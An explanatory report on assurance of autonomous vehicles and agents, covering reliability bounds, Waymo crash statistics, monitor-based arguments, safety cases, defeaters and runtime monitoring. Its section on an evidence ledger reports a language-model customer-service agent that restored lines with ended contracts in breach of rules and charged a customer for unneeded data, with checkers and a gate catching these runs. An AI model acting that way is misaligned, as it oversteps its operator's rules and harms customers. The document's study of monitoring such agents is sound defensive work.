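Aviation uses a much lower rate. American guidance includes one failure in a billion flight hours as an aid to judging whether a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable". Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how such a figure can arise in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically. If none of these 100 kinds of failure is to be expected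 during the life of the fleet, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

The rule of three then requires 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years for a single system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as its developers fix faults, still need too much testing. Driverless-car developers can similarly extrapolate the fall in how often human drivers take over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider this useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

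### Waymo's 220 million miles

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
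| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 50. Random variation can't explain the gap, even though three is a small count. The 95% upper bound on the expected number of crashes over that distance is 7.8, still about 85% below the benchmark.

Waymo selects and publishes these figures itself, but they come from crash reports that the American road safety regulator requires, and it lists the reports so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. It adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and it raises the benchmark for all injuries because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers. The benchmark also doesn't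 account for some other differences, such as the time of day. Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in the serious-injury count until it obtains the police report, and because the count is only 3, one or two late additions would change it noticeably.

This is strong evidence that the taxis have had injury crashes far less often than the average driver on surface streets in these five areas. It doesn't apply to motorways, snow or other companies' vehicles. The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 62% in Los Angeles.

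The record is too short to show whether the death rate is lower than that of human drivers, and the published category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over the same distance. Even a record with no deaths would give an upper bound of 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. That rate is a rough comparison because it includes motorways and rural roads.

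The evidence also became available only after the taxis had carried passengers for hundreds of millions of miles. A developer seeking approval for a new vehicle has no such record and needs another way to support a claim that its accident rate is low.

### A tested planner and a proved monitor

Littlewood and Rushby found one in the design of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Two separate systems, or channels, can each shut down its reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct. Its developers had to show that it failed on at most 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and far simpler, so it might have no design faults.

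Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels can underestimate how often both fail, because some demands are harder for both channels. Suppose each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, but all the failures happen in the hardest 1% of demands, where each channel fails on 1 in 10. If the channels fail independently within that 1%, both fail on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two overall probabilities would give 1 in a million.

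Littlewood and Rushby replace the second failure probability with a different quantity, the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. A perfect channel never has a critical failure, however long it operates. For the depot vehicle, let channel A be the planner, which normally brakes for obstacles, and channel B a monitor that brakes if the planner doesn't. The argument goes as follows:

1. The vehicle hits the obstacle only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
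2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. The probability of a collision is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect).

The multiplication in the last step assumes that, once the two probabilities are known, B's imperfection doesn't make A more likely to fail on a given demand. This is much weaker than assuming that the two channels fail independently. A hard demand can make both channels more likely to fail, but it can't change whether B has a flaw, because that was settled before the demand arose.

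Suppose the engineers disconnect the monitor and test the planner on 3,000 stops that represent the depot's normal mix of situations. It never fails, so they take its failure probability to be at most 1 in 1,000. If they put the chance that the monitor is imperfect at 1 in 100, the bound for the pair is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Testing the complete vehicle would take about 300,000 stops without a failure to support the same figure, so the proof that the monitor works replaces 99% of the tests.

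The 1 in 1,000 is a 95% bound rather than a known value, so the engineers have to account for that doubt in any result that uses it. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo. If an assessor is 95% sure of the planner's 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that the monitor's 1 in 100 is not too low, the assessor can be at least 85% sure of the product, 1 in 100,000. This rule is the union bound again, so it holds even if the assessor's two beliefs are related.

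### Causes that affect both channels

Beliefs about the two channels can be related because a common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, could affect both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of such causes:

probability of failure ≤ C + p(A fails) × p(B is imperfect)

In the example, C is 1 in 100,000 and the other two values are the same as above, so the total doubles to 1 in 50,000. Reducing each of the other two values to 1 in 10,000 would make their product 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 for claims about common causes, so C limits how low a total the whole argument can support.

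A depot vehicle's planner and monitor have an obvious common cause of failure if they use the same sensor. If that sensor misses 1 in 10,000 obstacles, the bound for the pair rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. Improving the proof would not help, so the engineers would do better to give the monitor its own sensor.

### Where the 1 in 100 comes from

The 1 in 100 is an estimated chance that the monitor has a flaw, not a measured failure rate. One interpretation treats the monitor as a random choice from all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same task, 1 in 100 of which would have a flaw. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take about 300 similar monitors with no flaws. Even 300 monitors that had never failed wouldn't fully show it, because a monitor that hasn't failed yet may still have a flaw. *Conservative claims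 for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* studies how to base the estimate on the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

Assessors rely heavily on judgement, considering how simple the monitor is, how much of it the proof covers, and how far they trust the tools that checked the proof. Littlewood and Rushby regard probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 as credible. They acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities, and they chose 1 in 100 as a cautious figure. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, because a monitor that has failed is certainly imperfect.

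Littlewood and Rushby count a monitor as perfect only if it will never have a safety-critical failure, so a monitor that correctly enforces the wrong requirement is imperfect. For example, a depot monitor that checks only the gap ahead is imperfect even if its proof is sound. The assessor has to include the chance of such mistakes in the 1 in 100, and that chance may well be larger than the chance of an error in the proof.

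Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding them had run dry while other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit was meant to warn of low fuel, but the designers had made the warning computer ignore its signals unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the unit should have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, because the distribution relates more directly to the aircraft's safety and monitoring it would have triggered an alarm much earlier.

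### Harm from needless interventions

A monitor that can stop the vehicle may also cause collisions by braking needlessly. Suppose the vehicle meets a million obstacles and the monitor reduces the expected number of collisions from 1,000 to 10. If the monitor also brakes needlessly 10,000 times, and a forklift runs into the back of the vehicle in 1 in 1,000 of those cases, that adds 10 collisions and raises the total from 10 to 20.

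A monitor can intervene needlessly even when the planner is working perfectly, so the planner's reliability doesn't reduce this risk. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that where false alarms are dangerous, the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect might have to be as low as 1 in a million. About 1 in 1,000 could be enough if tests also show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

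In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have prevented the blanking.

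### Combining prior belief with a clean record

The rule of three uses only the test record. Bayesian inference can combine that record with what the engineers know about the design. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the results come in. But nobody has evidence for a complete prior, so the assessor has to invent some of its details, and these can determine the answer when the record contains few or no failures.

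In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then uses whichever prior fits them and gives the least confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the death rate per mile is at most ε, the developer's goal, and wants to claim that it is at most p, which is higher than ε. The worst prior puts all the belief exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p, where a clean record is least able to expose it. After n miles without a death,

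confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ )

In their example, p is the human rate and ε is one hundredth of it. An assessor who starts 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. An assessor who starts 10% sure needs 476 million. The rule of three gives 275 million, though its 95% is a property of the test and not a degree of belief.

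The first assessor was already at least 90% confident in the claim before the car had driven a mile, and the 69 million miles add only 5 percentage points. Most of the final confidence depends on the assessor's original reasons for believing the claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could include a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A proved monitor can therefore reduce the amount of testing in a second way.

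The savings are more practical when the claim is modest. Zhao and colleagues consider industrial and agricultural vehicles on restricted sites, with a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of 1 in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 830 miles without a failure, while the rule of three requires 3,000.

The method requires a lot of driving when failures occur. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's 5 billion. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

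### Growing fleets and new software

Belief in perfection has a particular advantage over a whole fleet's lifetime. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives the chance of surviving n demands as

c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)ⁿ

where c is the probability that the system has no faults and f is its failure probability per demand if it has some. The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If c is 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of never failing. A system known to fail once in a million demands has only a 37% chance of surviving a million demands, and almost none of surviving ten million.

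The value of f is unknown, but an assessor can again assume the worst. With c at 90% before any operation, a fleet that has run without failure has at least a 97% chance of staying failure-free until it has doubled its total demands. Rushby uses this kind of reasoning to explain how aviation authorities can approve a new aircraft type after perhaps about a thousand test flights, when the type may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights. The early evidence has to support only the first months of a small fleet, whose record then supports the next months of a larger one.

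This reasoning applies better to a simple monitor than to a complete driving system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that driving software can't be expected to be fault-free, because it uses imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

Software updates also weaken the evidence from past driving. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the 69 million miles in the example above, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. This is more than the first version needed, because the assessor had a direct reason to trust that version but trusts the new one only by comparison.

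### Missing details in the record

In the most recent work on conservative Bayesian inference, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, but some logs record only that it failed. Although conservative Bayesian inference is a worst-case method, its results from such logs can be far too optimistic because it guards only against bad priors, not against missing detail.

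In one case, the assessor considers it possible that the monitor can never make one type of error. The assessor's belief that the monitor is good might then rest entirely on its never missing a danger, so a single missed danger would destroy that belief. No amount of failure-free operation afterwards would restore 95% confidence. An assessor who ignored the type of failure would conclude that a finite number of further successes was enough.

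Salako and Muhammad also drop the assumption that the monitor's decisions are independent, which the rule of three requires. In their example, if the assessor has any doubt about independence, the assessor's confidence rises at first as clean decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. This is because a very long clean run can mean either that the monitor is reliable or that conditions have stayed easy throughout.

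## Where does a certificate go in a safety case?

A safety case has to combine proofs, test counts and records from operation in one argument. A certificate belongs near the bottom of that argument, where it supports the claim about one hazard. Writing out the depot vehicle's argument in full shows how much of it depends on evidence other than the certificate.

### The top of the argument

The University of York publishes a template for such arguments, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). It divides the work into eight stages, from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system. Each stage ends with a pattern, a piece of argument in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the system's details.

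SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then splits into a claim about operation inside the operating domain and a claim about operation outside it. For the first, the developer identifies the hazardous scenarios, specifies how the system must behave to control them, and argues that the design meets the specification. The upper part of the depot vehicle's argument might look like this:

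- Top claim: the vehicle is acceptably safe to carry parcels between the depot's buildings for as long as it works there.
  - Inside its operating domain (dry roads, daylight, no more than 10 m/s), it controls every hazard on the safety team's list:
    - It does not drive into an obstacle ahead.
    - It does not turn or pull away into a person beside it.
    - It does not brake so hard that a vehicle behind runs into it.
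    - It does not move off while someone is loading it.
  - Outside that domain, for example when it starts to rain, it recognises the change and stops somewhere safe.

The certificate supports only the claim about obstacles ahead. A margin of 3 m doesn't show that the vehicle will stay still during loading, so the designers need another protection, such as a switch on the cargo door that cuts the motor. The proof assumes braking at 5 m/s² on a dry road, so the claim about rain needs separate evidence that the vehicle detects rain and can still stop on wet asphalt.

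The top of the argument also depends on the completeness of the hazard list. SACE marks such dependencies with a black square, called an assurance claim point, where the author must give a separate argument for trusting the item. The meaning of "acceptably safe" must also be justified. Hawkins and colleagues leave this definition to others because it involves law, ethics and how people perceive risk from machines. Suppose the depot accepts a collision with an obstacle ahead in at most 1 in 100,000 stops.

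### The claim that the filter prevents collisions

The claim about obstacles ahead depends on a narrower one, that the safety filter always keeps the gap at least as long as the stopping distance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl that include an argument of this kind. It has one claim about a machine-learning sensor, one about a guard that detects danger, and one about the recovery action. A "side claim" explains why these three together make the system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that the argument's structure is unremarkable and that the important reasoning is in the side claim.

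For the depot vehicle, the design-time proof supplies that reasoning. It shows that if the seven assumptions behind the certificate hold, every permitted action keeps the barrier value h at zero or above, and the vehicle stops short of the obstacle. Reviewers can check the proof without visiting the depot, but they need separate evidence from the depot for each assumption.

| Assumption | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
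|---|---|---|
| The constraint captures the hazard | Analysis of collisions and near misses at similar depots | Kinds of collision that nobody has recorded or imagined |
| The vehicle knows its state | Comparison of sensor readings with surveyed distances | Objects unlike those in the tests |
| The model is right to within the error allowance | Brake tests on the depot's asphalt | Wear, new tyres, heavier loads |
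| Disturbances stay within their limits | A survey of slopes, and a site rule that drivers chock parked trailers | Drivers who ignore the rule |
| A permitted action always exists | A proof that full braking always passes the check | Conflicts with constraints outside the proof |
| The vehicle carries out the action in time | Measurements of the delay between command and braking | Rare delays when the computer is overloaded |
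| Nothing bypasses the check | A review of every path to the brakes and motor | Later modifications |

Most of this evidence is statistical or a matter of judgement, so the conclusion is only as certain as the evidence allows.

Supporting every assumption by counting would take a very large number of stops. By the union bound, the depot's limit of 1 in 100,000 allows each of the seven assumptions to fail in at most 1 in 700,000 stops. For 95% confidence in all seven together, the engineers need about 99.3% confidence in each. That takes about 3.5 million stops with no failure of any assumption, whereas testing the complete vehicle for collisions takes about 300,000. The certificate therefore reduces testing only if the engineers can support most of the assumptions in other ways. For example, they can wire the brakes so that every command has to pass through the filter, or test the sensor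 thousands of times an hour on a bench.

SACE lets developers support a safety requirement with evidence about the system as a whole, an argument from its parts, or both. The depot's engineers would be wise to use both. Three thousand test stops are far too few to show that the vehicle meets the limit, but a single collision among them would reveal a mistake in the argument from the parts.

### What the log of certificates supports

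The vehicle also keeps a log of its action certificates. An entry might contain the time, a gap of 18 m, a speed of 10 m/s, the permitted action (braking at 3 m/s²), the predicted next h of 2.76 m and the software version. The vehicle adds one entry for every check, which comes to 72 million a year.

The log supports the claim that the check ran and that the constraint held for the recorded values, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. But if the real gap was 14 m and the sensor reported 18 m, the entry would look the same as a correct one. Another 72 million entries from the same sensor would not reveal the error. The log also contains nothing about people beside the vehicle, because the filter never measured their distance.

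Engineers can learn more from the log by comparing it with other records. If the brake controller keeps its own list of commands, any command with no matching certificate bypassed the check. Engineers can also compare each predicted h with the value the vehicle measured a tenth of a second later. If the measured value is repeatedly much lower, the brake model is probably wrong. This comparison doesn't test the sensor, because a sensor that always overstates the gap by 4 m distorts both values equally.

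### What a signature adds

After an accident, the operator might have a motive to edit the log, so the software signs each entry digitally. It first computes a hash of the entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the entry. It includes the previous entry's hash in the new one and signs the result with a secret key. Because the hashes form a chain, an investigator can detect a changed entry or one removed from the middle. The investigator can detect that entries are missing from the end only if an outside party, such as the insurer, holds a recent copy of the last hash.

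The same technique works for software agents. Suppose the purchasing agent's filter signs a permission showing that it checked a €380 order against a balance of €500, and the payment system signs a receipt when it pays. An auditor who finds a receipt with no matching permission knows that the payment bypassed the filter. If a permission has no receipt, the payment probably never happened.

In a safety case, a signed log supports the same claims as an unsigned one, with less doubt about tampering. The signature doesn't show that the decision was right, just as a manager's signed approval doesn't, and someone could have signed the log with a stolen key.

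### Defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach requires authors to look for defeaters, which are reasons why their own case might be wrong. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), authors must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement.

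Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, for example a report that the vehicle hit a pallet last week. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason for believing the claim, for example the discovery that all the brake tests used new pads. A reviewer of the depot's argument might raise these:

| Defeater | Possible answer |
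|---|---|
| The engineers tested the brakes only with new pads | Repeat the tests with pads at the wear limit, and replace pads before they reach it |
| The obstacle may be moving towards the vehicle | Add the obstacle's movement to the constraint |
| The planner and the filter use the same camera | Give the filter its own sensor |
| The remote control skips the filter | Route its commands through the filter |
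| The filter may brake needlessly and cause a collision from behind | Measure how often it does so, and analyse the effect on other traffic |
| The team may have missed a hazard | Accept the remaining risk, and investigate every new kind of near miss |

The second defeater is serious. The stopping-distance formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. If it is a forklift approaching at 2 m/s, it covers 5 m in the 2.5 s that the vehicle needs to react and stop. The vehicle then needs a gap of 20 m instead of 15 m, so its margin falls from 3 m to −2 m, a shortfall that no brake test would have revealed.

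Several of the others resemble defeaters that experts raised at workshops on the Dstl templates. Those experts also worried about guards that respond too slowly and tests that don't cover the whole permitted region. Bloomfield and colleagues group the remedies into gathering more evidence, simplifying the design, narrowing the claim and changing the argument. Their example uses machine learning only in the sensor, because the guards need higher assurance and learned behaviour might be impossible to verify.

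The requirement to answer every defeater covers only the defeaters that somebody has raised. Ariane 5's developers could have answered the objection "unless horizontal velocity builds up faster than on Ariane 4" by looking at the new rocket's trajectory, but they left the trajectory out of the specification. Chen and colleagues criticise Assurance 2.0 for having no standard way to divide up a case, which makes it hard to tell whether anything is missing. They propose reviewing each phase of development under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Reviewers who use such headings will look in more places, but they still can't establish that a list of defeaters is complete.

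Developers also lose track of defeaters they have already found. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 things to record about each defeater, including who found it, which component it affects, what risk remains after the remedy, and what should prompt another look. A card for the brake pads would list the wear limit as a condition of the answer and new pads from a different supplier as a reason to reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

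### Reviewing the argument in service

SACE covers only work done before deployment. Many of the conditions in the depot's argument can change afterwards, so engineers need dynamic assurance, a way to notice when a claim has stopped being true.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive the monitoring from the safety case. For each claim, they ask what could undermine it in service and what evidence would reveal this. They then choose something to monitor, a criterion for judging it and a trigger for action. In their self-driving car example, one trigger is the fleet missing pedestrians at a rate more than 10% above the rate in tests, and another is six months passing since the last camera calibration.

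For the depot vehicle, the result might look like this:

| What to monitor | Trigger | Claim to review |
|---|---|---|
| Real stopping distance minus calculated distance | Exceeds the allowance more often than in tests | The model is right to within the error allowance |
| Delay between command and braking | Longer than 0.5 s, even once | The vehicle carries out the action in time |
| Brake commands without a certificate | Any | Nothing bypasses the check |
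| Software version | Differs from the version that the engineers verified | The proof applies to this vehicle |
| Near-miss reports from staff | A kind that is not on the hazard list | The hazard list is complete |

When a trigger fires, the operator reviews every part of the argument that depends on it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow two outcomes. The operator can rebut the evidence, for instance by showing that a second sensor detected the pedestrians the first one missed. Otherwise the operator has to act, by lowering the speed limit, avoiding some places or taking the fleet out of service, and update the safety case.

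Some triggers are hard to measure. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't record the miss, so missed pedestrians can be counted only when another sensor, a human reviewer or a collision reveals them. The vehicle's own margins have the same weakness, since they are calculated from the perception that may be at fault.

Changes to the design can invalidate a proof as well. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) present a tool that regenerates part of the safety argument whenever the results of a probabilistic model checker change. They demonstrate it on a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. They also propose monitors that mark a claim as "reopened" when the robot violates an assumption in service, but so far they have implemented only the design stage.

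### When margins shrink without an accident

Operators may weaken a system's protections gradually because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the depot vehicle's error in stopping distance is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6 m, and the filter uses an error allowance of 1.8 m. After a year without a collision, the manager reduces the allowance to 1.2 m to speed up deliveries. The error now exceeds the allowance in about 1 in 44 stops, up from 1 in 740. Yet every margin in the log is still positive, and the vehicle may run for a long time without hitting anything.

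Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this practical drift. They link measurements to a model of how accidents develop, so engineers can estimate how much the risk has changed. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the runway markings are obscured, a backup has to disengage the network.

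Using invented figures, they suppose the backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. In service, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the network disengages, because this frees the runway sooner. Judged by the original requirement, the backup then fails in 4 of 10 taxiing operations. Adding these operations to the test results gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The new data also raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, an increase of 49%.

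A reviewer who looked only at the five-by-five grid that aviation engineers use to classify risks would see no change, because the event stays in the same "low" box. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to about 15 times the original, possibly before anyone has seen an accident.

Denney and Pai insist that engineers keep counting failures against the original requirement after the operators relax it. At the depot, this means counting the stops where the error exceeds 1.8 m, even though the filter now uses 1.2 m. Otherwise each relaxation would also change the standard for judging it.

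Choosing a trigger is harder than updating the estimate. Denney and Pai suggest a limit of two failures in ten operations for the backup. A backup that works 75% of the time, as it did in the tests, would exceed this limit in 47% of batches of ten. The limit is deliberately strict, but operators who get a false alarm from about half of all batches may soon start to ignore them. A larger batch would give fewer false alarms but would delay the warning.

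### A ledger for an AI agent

Evidence about AI agents also comes from several methods that support different claims. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) proposes a ledger that records what each piece of evidence establishes and for which system. Huang tests it on 456 recorded runs, four for each of 114 tasks, from a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a telephone company. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the failure counts don't describe current models.

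The benchmark checks only the outcome, and 231 runs failed that check. Huang then added three more checkers and a gate, one at a time.

| Method | What it examines | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | 19 company rules, over the whole run | 391 |
| Support checker | Whether the agent's own information justifies certain claims and purchases | 401 |
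| Early-warning monitor | Signs that a run is heading for failure | 407 |
| Gate | One forbidden action, before the agent carries it out | 407 |

Each checker found failures that the earlier ones had missed. In one run, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and then restored the line, which the rules forbid. The benchmark counted the run as a success because the agent ended by transferring the customer to a person, as the task required. In another run, the agent found that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, said there was plenty left, and then charged the customer $2 for more data. The charge broke no written rule, but the support checker flagged it because the agent's own information contradicted the reason for the purchase.

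The early-warning monitor agreed with the benchmark on 161 failures, where two unrelated methods with the same flagging rates would have agreed on about 93. Huang doesn't count this as independent confirmation, because the monitor was trained on the benchmark's verdicts. The monitor detected none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line after its contract had ended. A safety case that listed the benchmark and the monitor as separate support would count much the same evidence twice.

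The gate revealed no new failures, but it changed what Huang could claim about one rule. The agent broke the rule about ended contracts in 30 of the 32 recorded runs where it applied. When Huang replayed these runs, the gate rejected all 30 forbidden calls. The rule therefore holds exactly for an agent behind the gate, as long as every such call passes through the gate and the agent's record of the contract is kept. The guarantee concerns the recorded contract date, so if the company's database is wrong, the agent can still restore a line whose contract has ended, just as the depot vehicle can hit an obstacle whose position its sensor has reported wrongly.

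The ledger lists the agent with the gate and the agent without it as two different systems. The rule is established for the gated agent, but the ungated agent broke it 30 times. Huang doesn't transfer the other results to the gated agent, because nobody has observed what it does after a refusal. By the same reasoning, the depot's engineers can't simply reuse test results from before they installed the filter.

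That leaves 49 runs that no method flagged. Huang doesn't count them as safe, because each method detects only its own kind of failure, and a run can fail in a way that none of them covers. Even a rule with no violations gives limited assurance. The agent never made more than one call per message in 456 runs, which would put the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at 0.66% if the runs were independent. But the four runs of each task resemble each other, so counting the 114 tasks instead gives a bound of 2.6%.

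The ledger sorts requirements into three groups: established, addressed but not established, and not addressed by any method. The requirement "No violation of any company rule in real use, to within a stated risk" is in the last group. A low benchmark failure rate can't establish it, because the benchmark passes some runs that break the rules. Huang used simple stand-ins for several published methods, so the experiment tests the ledger, not the quality of those methods. This kind of ledger is useful for the depot too, where the proof, the brake tests and the log would each have a separate entry with its own scope.

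### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer with hundreds of claims to consider may want a single figure for confidence in the top claim. Several methods calculate one from judgements about the evidence. Some use ordinary probabilities in a Bayesian network that follows the argument's structure. Others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which generalises probability so that part of the belief can stay uncommitted. A person who has seen no brake tests can then give no support to either "the brakes are adequate" or "the brakes are inadequate", instead of 50% to each.

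Subjective logic works in a similar way. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use it to adjust confidence while a system is running. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1. With r good observations and s bad ones,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After 18 good brake tests and no bad ones, belief is 0.9 and uncertainty is 0.1. Ten more good stops would raise belief to 0.93. If two of those ten stops exceed the allowance, simply adding the counts lowers belief to 26 / 30, or 0.87. Herd and Heinemann consider this too mild a response to a safety warning, so they also move part of the belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the share of violations. If they move one-sixth of it, belief falls from 0.87 to 0.72.

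This rule makes the figure respond quickly to trouble, but the result is no longer a probability in the Bayesian sense. Herd and Heinemann demonstrated it on a detector for traffic cones that had found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests. The formula for uncertainty depends only on the number of observations, so it gives just 0.0008. They increased this uncertainty by judgement because the test images might not represent real roads. The runtime monitor compared the detector's output with the true positions of the cones, which were available only because the experiment ran in a simulator.

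The rule for combining claims can matter more than the evidence. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of six of the assumptions about the depot vehicle but only 10% sure that nothing bypasses the filter. Taking the lowest value gives 10% for the whole argument. Multiplying the values, as if they were independent, gives 7%. Averaging them gives 83%, which is misleading because the argument needs all seven assumptions. A reader who sees only "83%" at the top of the diagram cannot tell that one assumption is probably false.

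Graydon and Holloway surveyed methods of this kind. They doubted that methods needing a lot of work at each step would be feasible in practice, and found no empirical evidence that they scale to large arguments. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) try to answer this criticism by estimating the work involved, counting the decisions a user has to make in an argument with about 350 nodes, a typical size among six published cases.

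| Method | Typical number of decisions | Largest number of decisions | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 hours |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 hours |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 hours |

Certus is Diemert and Weber's method, in which users describe their beliefs in words such as "low" or "certain" and write rules for combining those beliefs. It includes both a minimum and an approximate average, so users still have to choose the right rule.

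The hours are estimates from a model, not measured times. The typical figures rest on three assumptions: software supplies sensible defaults for four steps out of five, each decision about how to combine claims takes 30 seconds, and each judgement about an item of evidence takes five minutes. The judgements about evidence account for about 11 of the 14 hours in the Bayesian method. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that someone signed a document, but is hardly enough to decide whether a set of brake tests represents a depot's roads. If each of the 132 items took an hour, the total would be about 135 hours. Much of that time would be spent reading and questioning the evidence, which a careful reviewer has to do whether or not anyone calculates a number.

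## What do developers and regulators ask for in practice?

Developers of driverless vehicles used to write safety cases mostly by choice. A voluntary standard listed what to include, and regulators relied mostly on fixed tests. The United Nations rules of June 2026 make a safety case part of the approval process in many countries. Developers of the most capable AI models have also promised safety cases, but they agree far less on what these should contain.

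### UL 4600

The American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, in 2020. The third edition, from 2023, added material on driverless lorries. A developer that claims to follow the standard must have a safety case covering the product's whole life, including maintenance and the behaviour of people around the vehicle. Most of the standard consists of long lists of topics, and the safety case's author must address each topic or explain why it does not apply.

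Under UL 4600, the developer chooses a definition of acceptable risk and defends it to an independent assessor. The standard does not require a particular notation, number of test miles or maximum accident rate. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds in service, like the triggers for the depot vehicle. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

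### The UN and EU rules

The UN rules exist in two versions with the same content because countries belong to two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a driverless vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals. A country that votes for a rule under this agreement must put it through its own rule-making process but may decide not to adopt it.

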